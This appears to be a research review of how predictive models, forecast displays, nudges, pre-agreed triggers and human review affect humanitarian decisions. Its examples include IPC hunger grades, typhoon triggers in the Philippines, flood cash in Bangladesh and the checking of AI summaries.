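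The full evaluation, *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, describes consensus partly as a way to get organisations to accept the final grades. This is an advantage over an average, because before the IPC existed, agencies published rival assessments of the same country, and the confusion slowed aid. But a grade that all the organisations can accept may not be the most accurate one.

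### What a model learns from the grades

Models trained on IPC grades, such as those of Machefer and colleagues, are likely to reproduce the committees' caution, although the studies described here did not test this. If committees tend to grade low in areas with conflicting indicators, and rainfall, prices or reports of fighting help a model to identify those areas, the model will predict too little hunger there.

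The published averages imply that the bunching affected roughly 300 to 450 areas, about 3% to 5% of the total, which committees moved from phase 3 to phase 2. These errors would be a small share of a model's training data, but they all concern areas near the line between the two phases, where a forecast is most likely to change a decision.

Testing a model against the committee's later grades would not reveal the problem. In a hypothetical country, 40 of 100 districts are really in phase 3 or worse. A cautious committee puts 30 of them in phase 3 and the other 10 in phase 2, and makes no other mistakes. One model reproduces the committee's grades exactly, and another grades every district correctly.

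| | Model that copies the committee | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Districts flagged | 30 | 40 |
| Agreement with the committee | 100% | 90% |
| Apparent false alarms | 0 | 10 |
| Districts judged correctly | 90% | 100% |

A developer who had only the committee's grades would choose the worse model. The same problem arises when evaluating the committees' own projections. According to the IPC's summary, the projections were not systematically too high or too low compared with the committees' later grades. But a projection and a later grade will also match if both are five points too low.

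A model trained on IPC grades can learn the effects of aid as well as the committees' caution, because the grades describe hunger after any aid has arrived. In Uganda, the IPC found that assistance had contributed significantly to better conditions among refugees, but it did not assume that aid would continue, because no funding was confirmed. A model without data on aid might learn that refugee settlements are fairly safe and keep predicting this after deliveries stop. If committees became less cautious in response to the 2025 study, their grades would rise even if hunger did not, and a model trained on the old grades would seem to have become less accurate.

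Developers can avoid relying on the committees' judgement by training a model on a household indicator, as WFP did with food consumption for HungerMap, but the model then has that indicator's weaknesses. In Afghanistan in 2021, a model that predicted the Food Consumption Score perfectly would have put 77% of people in phase 3 or worse, while one that predicted the coping index perfectly would have put 15% there.

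If a model learned from IPC grades, its forecasts are not independent of them, so agreement between the two adds less evidence than staff may think. Michelson and colleagues suggest that machine learning could support the committees' work, but a committee that consulted a model trained on IPC grades would partly be consulting its own earlier judgements. An independent check would need an outcome that the committee did not decide, such as measurements of malnutrition in children. The researchers are now studying how well the different indicators predict malnutrition.

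## Changing how data and predictions are shown

Redesigning a screen or a form costs far less than running new surveys or building a new model. A designer can add a range to a forecast, label patchy data, explain a score or pre-fill some answers. Humanitarian staff have told researchers how they use forecasts, but trials of these changes have mostly involved laypeople, including the trial closest to aid work, which Paulus ran in February 2022. Paulus knew of no earlier experiment on reducing confirmation bias in a humanitarian setting.

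### Pre-filled answers and warnings

Paulus ran a four-step experiment to test two nudges, which are small changes in how a screen or form presents a choice. A default nudge fills in an answer that the user can change, and a warning nudge adds a caution.

1. Participants imagined managing an aid organisation in a country at war. They had no data and could afford to deliver either food or shelter, so they had to pick one.
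2. They then received two datasets. One supported their choice and covered either 80 or 20 of the country's 100 districts, depending on the group they were in. The other supported the opposite choice and covered all 100.
3. Each dataset came with five recommendations, such as providing more money for shelter. Participants rated the importance of all ten from 1 to 5 for a briefing to headquarters.
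4. They chose between food and shelter again.

One group saw blank rating fields. A second group saw blank fields and a warning that the supporting recommendations could lead them into confirmation bias. A third group saw fields already filled in, with a rating of 1 for the supporting recommendations and 5 for the opposing ones. The study did not use a predictive model.

Paulus measured confirmation bias as a participant's average rating of the supporting recommendations minus their average rating of the opposing ones. The score ranges from −4 to 4. Because the opposing dataset was more complete, a careful reader should arguably have scored below zero.

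| Comparison | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Supporting data from 20 districts instead of 80 | About 0.07 in one direction or the other (p = .484) |
| Warning instead of no nudge | 0.04 higher (95% confidence interval from 0.23 lower to 0.32 higher) |
| Pre-filled ratings instead of no nudge | 0.54 lower (95% confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.81 lower) |

The first figure was calculated from the published statistics. Only the pre-filled ratings made a significant difference. The interval for the warning is compatible with a modest benefit, and Paulus cites an earlier experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which a warning made people engage more with web pages that opposed their view. Paulus suspects that an unfamiliar crisis, contradictory data and a warning were too much for laypeople to absorb at once, and that experienced staff might respond better.

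The participants were 606 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, 508 of them American. Paulus recruited 1,040 but excluded 434 who finished in under two minutes. The average time was four minutes, which is short for reading a scenario, comparing two datasets and rating ten recommendations.

### Did the pre-filled ratings improve anyone's judgement?

There was little confirmation bias to reduce. Judging from the published statistics, the group with no nudge had an average score of about 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero and means people rated the two datasets about equally. The pre-filled ratings moved the average to about −0.45, so they created a preference for the opposing dataset.

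The default used the same 1-to-5 scale as the outcome, which makes this change hard to interpret. Someone could leave all ten answers untouched without thinking about the data, and would score −4. If one in eight people in that group did so and the rest answered like the group with no nudge, the average would fall by the whole 0.54. Excluding the fastest participants probably removed some of these people, but not necessarily all.

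Anchoring could produce the same result even if no participant left the form as it was. A participant who would have given a recommendation a 3 might start from the pre-filled 5 and stop at 4. Paulus explains the nudge partly in this way, as a default that people centre their assessment on. If so, the nudge relies on anchoring, itself a bias, to counter another bias.

The dissertation's appendix also describes the defaults the other way round, with supporting recommendations rated 5 and opposing ones rated 1. This is probably a mistake, because it would mean that ratings moved away from the default. But anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version participants saw.

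The final choice between food and shelter is a better test, because the form did not fill it in. Participants with lower bias scores were more likely to change their original choice. The regression implies that about 29% of people with a score of 0.09 would switch, and about 37% of those with a score of −0.45. However, people who had already decided to switch would naturally rate the opposing recommendations higher. Paulus does not report whether more people switched in the group with pre-filled ratings, the comparison that would show whether the nudge changed decisions.

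Another test would be to pre-fill the ratings to favour the worse dataset. If people followed these ratings just as readily, the default would be influencing their choices without helping them judge the evidence.

The designer of a pre-filled form has to know in advance which dataset is better. Paulus knew because the experiment specified the coverage. A real dataset may cover every district but be a year old, or come from interviews that officials sat in on. If the designer knows that one dataset is much worse, it may be simpler to remove it or tell staff why they should not use it. Pre-filled answers also give power to whoever sets them. In Yemen, managers reworked figures that donors disliked. They could have used a default to make their preferred number the easiest to submit.

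### Data-quality labels

A data-quality label shows how complete, recent or reliable the data are. The line stating that a dataset covered 20 of 100 districts was a simple example, and it had no detectable effect. Paulus concludes that people give too little weight to problems with data quality.

This may be partly because participants rated how important each recommendation was, not how much they trusted it. One recommendation said that severe weather was coming and people needed shelter. This would be important even if the data came from only 20 districts, although a reader should be less sure that it was true.

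The label also left participants to work out what the missing districts meant for their decision. In an invented example, shelter is the main need in three-quarters of the districts surveyed.

| Districts surveyed | Surveyed districts where shelter is the main need | Possible total among all 100 districts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 60 to 80 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 to 95 |

With 80 districts surveyed, shelter is certain to be the main need in most of the country, whatever the other 20 would have reported. With only 20 surveyed, it might be the main need almost everywhere or almost nowhere. A label giving the range in the last column would be more useful than one giving only the number of districts surveyed, because it shows whether the missing data could change the decision. Calculating the range requires no assumption about why data are missing, so it holds even if the worst-hit districts could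 not report.

Labels can also mislead. Completeness is easier to measure than political interference, so a dataset that covers every district badly may still get a good label. Staff may also ignore a district labelled "low-quality data", even though its data may be poor because it is under siege. A map can at least avoid presenting missing data as low risk by showing unsurveyed districts in grey.

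### Ranges and probabilities

A forecast of 30,000 hungry people looks equally certain whether the plausible range is 28,000 to 32,000 or 10,000 to 60,000. Showing the range lets an office decide whether to order food for 30,000 people or prepare for the upper figure.

Many practitioners already use forecasts that give probabilities. In *Managing basis risks effectively*, Thompson and Gibbins (2026) surveyed 28 people who design, run, evaluate or fund schemes that release aid before a predicted flood, storm or drought, and interviewed six. Of the 28, 22 used such forecasts. The sample was not meant to be representative, and they did not test any ways of showing forecasts.

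Even a well-calibrated forecast will sometimes miss, but extra misses occur when its probabilities are wrong. A percentage on a screen doesn't show staff whether the forecast is calibrated.

A record of past forecasts could fill that gap. Suppose the screen also shows that floods followed 11 of the last 20 forecasts of 75%. If the true chance had been 75% each time, there would be only about a 4% chance of 11 or fewer floods, so staff would have good reason to assume a lower chance than the forecast gives. But many humanitarian models lack such a record for each district, because they are too new or their outcomes are poorly recorded.

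Extra detail also makes a display harder to use. Thompson and Gibbins found that practitioners valued simplicity because it kept a scheme manageable and made its decisions easier to explain to others. One interviewee preferred "something simple that more people can understand" to something fancy.

The wording of a probability can change how professionals react. In *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 231 county emergency managers in the United States, most of whom had at least ten years' work experience. Each read one of four versions of a flood forecast for a community of 1,000 homes. Of those told that "1 out of every 10 homes" could be severely damaged or destroyed, more than 30% called the risk not at all acceptable, compared with fewer than 15% of those told there was a "0.1 probability" that homes could be damaged or destroyed.

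Readers could interpret the two versions differently, although the researchers treat them as the same number in different words. The first could mean that the flood would ruin about 100 homes. The second could mean a 10% chance that it would ruin all 1,000 and a 90% chance that it would ruin none. The average loss is 100 homes either way, but the two situations call for different preparations, so some of the managers may have been responding sensibly to an unclear sentence. A forecast should state what the probability refers to, for example "a 10% chance that the river floods the whole district".

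It is less clear whether frequencies or probabilities are easier to understand. Wernstedt and colleagues cite evidence that most people do better with frequencies, but also a study of wind forecasts that found the opposite. Their own participants were managers, who resemble aid staff more than most laypeople do, but the managers dealt with hypothetical floods in their own counties. Only 17% of those invited took part.

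### Sets of possible answers

Where the answer is a category, such as an IPC phase, a model can list several possible answers instead of a range. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing how long the list should be. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) describes it as a wrapper that developers usually put around a model they have already trained. In one common version, a developer with 99 past hunger forecasts and the phases that followed would do this:

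1. For each past forecast, look up the probability that the model gave to the phase that actually followed.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 20%.
3. For each new district, list every phase to which the model gives at least 20%.

If the model gives a district a 5% chance of phase 1, 45% of phase 2, 35% of phase 3 and 15% of phase 4, the list contains phases 2 and 3. Lists made this way will include the right phase at least 90% of the time on average. To raise that to 95%, the developer would use the 95th probability instead. If that probability is 12%, the list also includes phase 4. Greater confidence therefore makes the list longer and less useful.

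The guarantee holds only if new districts resemble the past cases, which is doubtful when a war starts or surveys stop. It also applies only to the average across all districts, so the lists could include the right phase in 860 of 900 calm districts but only 40 of 100 emergencies and still reach 90%. Because committees assigned the past phases, the list is likely to contain the phase a committee would assign, which may be too low.

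*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) provides the best evidence that such lists help people. The trial divided 450 paid participants into nine groups of 50, one for each combination of three tasks and three displays. The tasks included recognising objects in photographs and emotions in text. People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with lists of a fixed length, with medium-sized differences in all three tasks. The two types of list contained the right answer equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter on average and their length showed how unsure the model was. In most comparisons, the display made no significant difference to how long people took.

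*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) reports an earlier, less encouraging experiment, in which participants classified 18 images with either the model's single best guess or a conformal list. Those with lists trusted the model more (an average rating of 8.0, compared with 5.9) and found it more useful, but they were no more accurate. This does not contradict the 2024 trial, which compared lists with other lists rather than with a single answer. For an aid organisation, a display that increases trust without improving decisions could do harm if the model is poor.

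A long list of possible answers is less of a problem for readers who can check which one is right. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who picks the right answer whenever it is on the list and a guesser who picks from the list at random. If a list of four contains the answer 96% of the time, the expert is right 96% of the time and the guesser 24%. With a list of two that contains it 90% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 45%. A botanist can often recognise the right plant in a list of names, but an analyst choosing between phases 2 and 3 for a district that nobody can enter has much less evidence to check the options against, and may be closer to the guesser.

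Aid decisions are further complicated because sending aid changes the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) argues that a single set of possible outcomes is then not enough, and develops a procedure that produces a collection of sets. In an invented example, an organisation can send food to one of two districts, and roads limit how many villages its trucks can reach in District A.

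| | Hungry people without food aid | Hungry people with food aid |
|---|---|---|
| District A | 30,000 to 34,000 | 27,000 to 31,000 |
| District B | 18,000 to 24,000 | 4,000 to 9,000 |

Aid would reduce the number of hungry people by at least 9,000 in District B (18,000 − 9,000) and by at most 7,000 in District A (34,000 − 27,000). District B is therefore the better choice wherever the true figures lie within these ranges, although a forecast showing only hunger without aid would put District A first. To produce such a table, developers would need data on what happened in similar districts with and without aid, which are scarcer than data on hunger.

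### Explaining a prediction

An explanation shows what a prediction is based on, for instance that high food prices added 20 points to a district's risk score. Explanations help mainly because staff can check them against what they know. If the display also shows that the price is a national average because the district sent no data, an officer can phone a trader there to ask the local price. Without the explanation, the officer could only accept or reject the whole score.

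The child welfare screeners who used Sibyl caught an error of this kind, but that study did not test whether explanations improved decisions.

De Brito Duarte and Campos list explanations among the proposed remedies for automation bias, but describe several ways explanations can make the problem worse. Users may look only at the parts that fit their existing view, or take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is reliable. Explanations that aim to be complete, or that set out the case for and against every option, can take so much effort to read that people give up and follow the system's advice. De Brito Duarte and Campos base these warnings on other people's research and report no trial of their own.

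Whether an explanation helps probably depends on how much work it saves. An explanation that lets an officer confirm the one doubtful price in five minutes makes a mistake easier to catch. A list of 90 variables, most of them unfamiliar, makes checking no easier, and a tired officer may find its length reassuring. It would be more practical to show the three or four inputs that mattered most and mark any that were old or had been filled in because data were missing.

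An explanation of a prediction describes what the model used, so it cannot reveal a siege or a closed market that is missing from the data. It can also be accurate when the model is wrong. If a model has wrongly learned to treat refugee settlements as safe, the explanation will correctly show that living in a settlement lowered the score.

### Judging before seeing the prediction

Asking staff to record their own estimate before they see the model's is meant to make them think about the case instead of starting from the model's answer. De Brito Duarte and Campos group this with other techniques that force users to engage, such as checklists and showing the model's advice only on request. They warn that a user who has already formed an opinion may accept a matching prediction without further thought, and that a complicated procedure can make users less engaged.

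The experiments with doctors and laypeople had mixed results, partly because the models differed in accuracy. The face-matching results of Kokje and colleagues give an idea of when the procedure is worthwhile. Suppose that analysts answering a yes-or-no question behave like the participants there, keeping a right first answer 84% of the time when the model contradicts it and giving up a wrong one 59% of the time. Suppose also that they are right 70% of the time on their own and make mistakes independently of the model's. If the model is right with probability a, their final answers will be right with probability

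0.7a + 0.7 × 0.84 × (1 − a) + 0.3 × 0.59 × a = 0.588 + 0.289a

The three terms cover the cases in which the analyst and the model are both right from the start, the analyst rightly rejects the model's prediction, and the analyst corrects a mistake because of the model's prediction.

| Model alone | Analyst alone | Analyst judges first, then sees the model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 76% |
| 80% | 70% | 82% |
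| 95% | 70% | 86% |

The combination is more accurate than the model alone when the model's accuracy is below about 83%. Above that, the analysts' first answers reduce accuracy. Judging first therefore protects against a mediocre or untested model, but it loses accuracy if the model turns out to be excellent. The calculation probably overstates the benefit of judging first, because analysts and models often make the same mistakes. On the other hand, analysts might learn to resist a poor model more than the participants resisted a very accurate one.

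The procedure takes time for every case, including the easy ones. An office could limit it to districts near a cut-off for aid.

### Keeping conflicting assessments apart

The remedies so far are for staff who have one prediction to read, but staff often have two assessments that disagree. The usual response is to average them. *A machine learning approach to deal with ambiguity in the humanitarian decision-making* (Grass, Ortmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that estimates of the share of displaced people in one Syrian subdistrict ranged from 15% to 74%. Averaging the extremes would give about 45%, a figure neither source supports, and would hide the disagreement from anyone using it.

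Grass and colleagues instead work out what each source implies for the decision. They tested the method on where to open shelters in Idleb, in north-west Syria. One source, the 2019 Humanitarian Needs Overview, drew on household surveys. The other came from the REACH initiative, which interviewed three to seven well-informed people in each community. Planners could open up to ten shelters among 26 subdistricts. Each shelter could hold 80,000 people and serve places within 35 kilometres. The method has five steps.

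1. Turn each source's estimates into many scenarios. The researchers generated 500 per source, each with a possible number of people needing shelter in every subdistrict.
2. Find the best set of shelters for each scenario, and calculate how many fewer people would get shelter if planners used that set and a different scenario came true.
3. Group together scenarios whose best plans are good substitutes for each other. This is the machine learning part.
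4. Check which sources appear in each group. A group that contains scenarios from both means that the sources point to similar decisions there, even if their numbers differ.
5. Give each scenario a weight based on these groups, and find the one plan that shelters the most people across all of them.

The measure used in the second step distinguishes the method from others. In an invented example, plan A is best for scenario A and plan B is best for scenario B.

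| | People sheltered under plan A | People sheltered under plan B |
|---|---|---|
| If scenario A is true | 50,000 | 42,000 |
| If scenario B is true | 57,000 | 60,000 |

Using the wrong plan loses 8,000 places in scenario A and 3,000 in scenario B, which add up to a distance of 11,000 between the scenarios. If one source reported that 10,000 people needed shelter in the north and 5,000 in the south, and another reported 20,000 and 8,000, a planner who could open only one shelter would choose the north either way. The distance would be zero, and the planner would not need to settle which source was right.

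The researchers also measure how much two plans differ. *A Machine Learning Approach to deal with Ambiguity* (Grass, Ortmann and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example with five possible locations. One plan opens shelters at locations 1, 2 and 3, and the other at 2, 3 and 4. The plans differ only at locations 1 and 4, so the difference is two out of five, or 0.4.

### What the method found in Idleb

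Two subdistricts, Idleb and Maaret Tamsrin, had a shelter in the best plan for more than 80% of the 1,000 scenarios. Ten had one in fewer than 20%. The other 14 were contested, so extra data would be most useful there. The scenarios formed nine groups. Only one group included scenarios from both sources, and it had just one from the Needs Overview, so the two sources led to different decisions as well as different numbers.

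The researchers then tested three plans on 5,000 new scenarios per source. The table shows how many fewer people each plan sheltered, on average, than the best plan for that source.

| | Average of all scenarios | All scenarios kept, with equal weight | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the Needs Overview is right | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| If REACH is right | 22,789 | 583 | 68 |
| Total | 22,790 | 589 | 68 |

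Averaging was clearly the worst approach, although 22,789 people are less than 3% of the 800,000 places available. Almost all the improvement came from keeping the scenarios separate. Grouping and weighting saved another 521 places, a small gain for a procedure that few field offices could run or explain. An office with a spreadsheet could get much of the benefit by comparing a few plans under each source.

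The size of the benefit also depends on the set-up. In the 2021 version, with larger shelters that served a wider area, averaging lost 1,159 places in total. In tests with five made-up sources, it lost about 53,000 when the sources differed moderately but only 6,000 when they differed widely, because the widely differing estimates led to more similar locations. The distance between two estimates is therefore a poor guide to how much harm averaging will do.

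The weights are harder to defend. The researchers had equal confidence in both sources, but the method gave scenarios from the Needs Overview four times as much weight as those from REACH. They reason that the Needs Overview scenarios were spread over more groups, which reflects uncertainty more realistically. Yet they also call REACH more credible because its scenarios agreed more closely on where to put shelters. A planner might struggle to justify the result to a donor.

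The list of safe choices is also less reliable than it looks. When the researchers made one overall plan for each source, only Ma'arrat An Nu'man, Dana and Darkosh appeared in both plans. All three were among the 14 contested subdistricts, so neither of the two listed as safe was in both plans. A likely reason is that several combinations of neighbouring subdistricts can shelter almost the same number of people, so small changes in the numbers change which ones are chosen. Planners should compare how many people each plan shelters under each source before they treat any single location as essential.

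Sources can agree and still be wrong, because both may have missed the same villages. The test also measured each plan against scenarios built from the two assessments, not against the number of people who turned out to need shelter. No planner used the results, so it is unknown whether seeing the contested locations would have changed anyone's decision.

### What a trial with aid staff would take

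None of these tests measured how changing a display affects the decisions of humanitarian staff. Thompson and Gibbins questioned practitioners but gave them no displays to compare. The professional groups most similar to humanitarian staff are the US emergency managers and the child welfare screeners, and only the emergency managers took part in a randomised comparison.

One obstacle to a trial is recruiting enough people. If aid workers' ratings varied as much as those in Paulus's experiment, a trial would need about 73 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.54 points. An effect half as large would require about 290 per group. Paulus and colleagues recruited only 21 crisis experts for their survey experiment in 2021.

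Paulus suggests getting around this by adding nudges, such as labels or defaults, to the Humanitarian Data Exchange, the UN platform where aid organisations share data, and comparing which datasets people select with and without them. Researchers would then be studying staff during their normal work, without asking them to imagine a crisis. The comparison would show whether a nudge changes which datasets staff select, but researchers would have to follow some of the staff further to learn whether they made better decisions.

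## Changing how organisations reach decisions

Organisations can also change who makes a decision, when, and by what rule. Aid groups already use several such measures, but few researchers have tested whether these measures reduce bias.

| Measure | Problem it targets | Evaluation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-agreed triggers | Hesitation, political pressure, selective use of forecasts | A randomised trial of early cash and a review of past activations, but no comparison with human judgement |
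| Evidence ratings | Treating weak data like strong data | No known trial of their effect on decisions |
| Outside review of models | Developers' blind spots | Published reviews, but no comparison with unreviewed models |
| Appointed critic | Confirmation bias, silence in groups | No known trial with aid staff |
| Debiasing training | Confirmation bias | A study of government risk analysts |
| Human review of AI outputs | Model errors, automation bias | Aid groups' own accounts |

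### Letting a forecast release the money

In anticipatory action, aid organisations agree on a plan and set money aside before a disaster. A forecast above a set level, called a trigger, releases the money. Staff do not have to argue for spending while the outcome is uncertain, and they cannot dismiss a forecast for contradicting their expectations or embarrassing a government.

The alternative to a fixed trigger is a committee that judges each case, as at the Start Fund, which pays for early action by aid organisations. Thompson and Gibbins point out that such a committee can respond to events that no model forecasts, such as an expected surge of people across a border. But it may be slower and less consistent, and its members bring their own biases. Insurers prefer fixed triggers because they can write an objective rule into a contract. GSDRC's *Triggers to scale up assistance in advance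 of shocks* distinguishes "hard" triggers, which start an intervention automatically, from "soft" ones, an intermediate form that starts a discussion about whether to intervene.

### A typhoon trigger in the Philippines

In 2021 OCHA introduced a hard trigger for typhoons in the Philippines, based on a machine learning model that estimates how many houses a coming typhoon will destroy. According to PreventionWeb's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*, the Red Cross data team 510 trained the model on more than 60 past events, using around 40 predictors. If the estimate crossed a set threshold at least 72 hours before landfall, a UN emergency fund would release up to $7.5 million, mainly to give cash to more than 250,000 people in two regions.

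Three months after the scheme's approval, Typhoon Rai damaged 1.9 million homes and killed hundreds of people. The storm had strengthened rapidly less than 24 hours before landfall. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review of 510's Typhoon Model and Its Use in the Philippines* reports that the forecasts missed the scale of the damage until it was too late, so the trigger released nothing. The model had shown this weakness before the scheme began. It predicted an extreme event only a few hours before Typhoon Goni made landfall in 2020. The estimate for Typhoon Phanfone in 2019 crossed the threshold 12 hours before landfall, too late for any planned action.

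OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), which contains the current rules, adds a second way to release the money. If the storm has not met the model's threshold by the 72-hour mark, the agencies can still agree to release the money for a super typhoon, with sustained winds of at least 185 km/h. OCHA has thus restored a committee decision, but only for releasing money when the threshold has not been met.

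A trigger rule can fail even with a perfect forecast if its designers chose the wrong thing to measure. Typhoon Kalmaegi had killed 153 people in the Philippines by 7 November 2025, according to OCHA's *Philippines* (2025), but it did not meet the Philippine Red Cross's trigger, which is based on wind speed. Most of the damage came from rain, floods and landslides, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Philippine Red Cross acts to protect people*. A trigger based on destroyed houses might have done no better. OCHA's early count listed only 487 of them, so even a perfect forecast of that number would have been far below a threshold of 5,000.

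For the second storm, Fung-wong, the UN fund allocated nearly $6 million before landfall. The United Nations says the fund released money within two minutes of the agencies' confirmation. OCHA attributes the release to the wind-speed rule. However, WFP's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (2025), which uses the storm's local name, reports that 510's model reached its threshold four days ahead. WFP was using separate German money in regions outside OCHA's scheme, which may explain the difference. It is unclear whether the model alone would have triggered the release of the UN money.

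### What evaluations of triggers have measured

The strongest evidence comes from floods in Bangladesh in July 2024, where the trigger had two stages. Agencies prepared if a forecast gave a more than 50% chance that the Brahmaputra would reach a flow expected once in ten years. They acted if a second forecast, up to five days ahead, predicted that the river would be at least 0.85 metres above its danger level.

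The Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025) describes a randomised trial during these floods, with 2,250 households in each of three groups. Every household received about $43. One group got it two days before the flood, another about three weeks after the peak, and the third about eight weeks after the peak. Households that got the cash early had more secure food supplies and better mental health, and were less likely to cope in harmful ways. These advantages lasted between eight weeks and three months.

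The trial shows that early money helps when a flood comes. It did not compare the trigger with a committee, so it cannot show whether fixed rules lead to better decisions than people make.

The *Pilot phase Review* (2025) from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) covers a simplified type of early action protocol. By June 2025, national societies had activated five of these protocols. The hazard arrived in three cases, and in two of those the activation came much closer to the event than planned. Five cases are too few to judge the triggers, because even if each forecast had a 75% chance of being right, there would be a 37% chance of three or fewer of the five being right.

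False alarms are also a normal part of early action schemes. Suppose early action costs $6 million and would prevent $15 million of harm if the storm strikes. Acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike is above 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. At a 50% chance, ten activations would cost $60 million and prevent $75 million of harm, although half would be false alarms. But Thompson and Gibbins found that many organisations are very sensitive to false alarms, which can erode trust in a scheme.

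### Judgement moves to the design stage

A trigger still relies on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier, when they choose the model, the threshold, the regions and the kind of damage that counts. In the example, a designer who valued the prevented harm at $8 million instead of $15 million would set the threshold at 75%.

An earlier version of OCHA's typhoon rule contained a judgement of this kind. Its threshold ranged from a 50% chance of 80,000 destroyed houses to a 95% chance of at least 5,000. The first is 40,000 houses on average and the second is 4,750, so the designers wanted over eight times as much expected damage before acting on the less certain forecast. They may have had good reasons, such as the harm false alarms would do to the scheme's reputation, but a biased fear of blame could have produced the same rule.

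The weights inside a model can also affect its alerts. Pedersen chose the initial weights in CERES, the famine warning system, by judgement. When these weights change by 20%, four of the 43 regions move to a different alert level.

Deciding at the design stage gives designers months instead of hours and lets them test a rule on past storms. Outsiders can also read the rule. But a mistake in it affects every storm until someone corrects it, and designers often lack the evidence they need. Thompson and Gibbins found that users do not routinely test forecasts on the outcome that matters for the decision, and often pick a forecast because it is available and its provider has a good reputation. One interviewee did not rely on the model's own figures for how rare an event was, and adjusted the thresholds until the scheme activated about as often as intended.

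### Outside review of models

The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer Review Framework for Predictive Analytics in Humanitarian Response* (2019) offers aid organisations an independent check on a model and its planned use. Reviewers assess technical rigour, operational readiness and ethics, according to Poirier's *A framework for the responsible use of predictive analytics*. The review is meant to catch assumptions that developers may have stopped noticing.

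The typhoon model was the first trigger in an OCHA scheme to go through this process. Two doctoral researchers reviewed it, one covering the technical aspects and the other the ethics. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Typhoon impact model* (2022) reports that they found, among other things, that the model performed poorly for very low and very high damage. They asked how much the decision to act depended on the model and what agencies would do if it missed a storm. The Centre also asked for a fuller justification of the damage thresholds.

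These were the right questions, but the review ran from September 2021 to July 2022, and OCHA had approved the scheme at the start of that period. Typhoon Rai struck during the review. The Centre then recommended planning for storms that strengthen suddenly. OCHA added the wind-speed rule to its framework only after reviewing the 2024 typhoon season.

Nobody appears to have compared reviewed models with unreviewed ones, so the benefit of reviews is uncertain. The published reviews may also give too favourable a picture. The organisation that submits a model has the final say on whether to publish the results, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *From Analytics to Action*.

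A review also goes out of date when the model changes. Vota (2026), in *Our Current Procurement Systems Buy Trucks, Not AI Software*, warns that suppliers of commercial AI can alter a product after selling it, sometimes without the buyer noticing. Vota cites a test in which the accuracy of the language model GPT-4 on one maths task fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. The typhoon model is open source, which makes changes easier to trace, but its reviewers still had to ask for a separate release of each version. Reviewers never see many AI tools, because staff open personal accounts with commercial chatbots.

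### Ratings of evidence quality

IPC committees score each source on how sound its method was and how recent its data are, and the IPC publishes an overall evidence level with the grades. These ratings discourage people from treating weak data like strong data, but, like data-quality labels, they can miss political interference.

Readers may ignore a rating, as laypeople seemed to do with the coverage figures in Paulus's online experiment. A rating has more effect when a rule depends on it, as with the technical requirements for FAO and WFP's yearly hunger count. Such a rule keeps weak figures out but leaves more gaps in coverage.

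Another possible rule would require staff to look more closely at any area with poor evidence before giving it low priority. Utkar describes analysts who do this after learning that risk scores can be too low where data are missing. This seems sensible, but no trial has measured either rule's effect on decisions.

### Appointed critics and debiasing training

An appointed critic argues against the choice a group prefers. This is supposed to counter confirmation bias and spare other members the awkwardness of objecting. The teams in The Hague knew that their files differed but still relied on one member's file. A critic could have refused to accept any map until someone explained which file it came from and what the other files contained.

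An appointed critic who has no extra information can only ask questions, and colleagues may discount objections that they know are part of the job. It would probably help to give the critic a concrete task, such as spending half an hour looking for a figure that would change the decision. Trials with humanitarian teams seem to be lacking, so for aid work this is only a recommendation.

The evidence for debiasing training is better. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found that training reduced confirmation bias among the government risk analysts they studied. The study used only test questions, so it doesn't show whether trained analysts would abandon a bad plan they had already defended in front of colleagues.

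Training people to question AI may not fully protect them either. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had received AI training but still did worse when given flawed suggestions, although they might have done even worse without it.

### Human review in practice

Many aid groups now rely on a person to check what an AI produces. One example is Data Friendly Space's GANNET SituationHub, which uses a language model to summarise reports on a crisis but does not make forecasts. Mahanta and Johnson, in *Beyond the algorithm*, describe several errors that people caught.

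After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the system took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed this during a manual review, and staff excluded the material. In another case, the system cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report on Cameroon. It also merged Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were. Staff corrected this by making the system report on each governorate separately.

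Data Friendly Space can also check outputs more carefully when more is at stake. Reviewers may quickly scan background information for obvious errors, but thoroughly review outputs that affect the allocation of aid. Mahanta and Johnson give the organisation's own account. They describe some mistakes that reviewers caught but report no error rates, so it is unclear how many others the reviewers missed.

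The Humanitarian Leadership Academy drew on its own expertise for its May 2026 guide, *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*. The guide advises aid groups to decide in advance where a person must check an output, choose a reviewer with the right knowledge and authority, make outputs easy to override and name someone who is accountable. Its sample checklist includes a question about whether an output reflects genuine need or a gap in the data. The guide reports no test of whether the checklist improves decisions.

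The guide recommends documenting every override, but an office that records only overrides cannot find the wrong outputs that staff accepted. It would also have to check a random sample of accepted outputs. The guide also claims that checking a finding always does less harm than acting on a flawed one. This is too strong, because most outputs may be right and a delay can lead to deaths.

Staff at the International Rescue Committee (IRC) scored an AI assistant's replies for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before the IRC used it to help answer questions from refugees and other people in crisis. The share of replies that passed rose from 52% to 77%, according to *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why* (Annan, 2026). Almost a quarter still failed, so the IRC had a person review every reply and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

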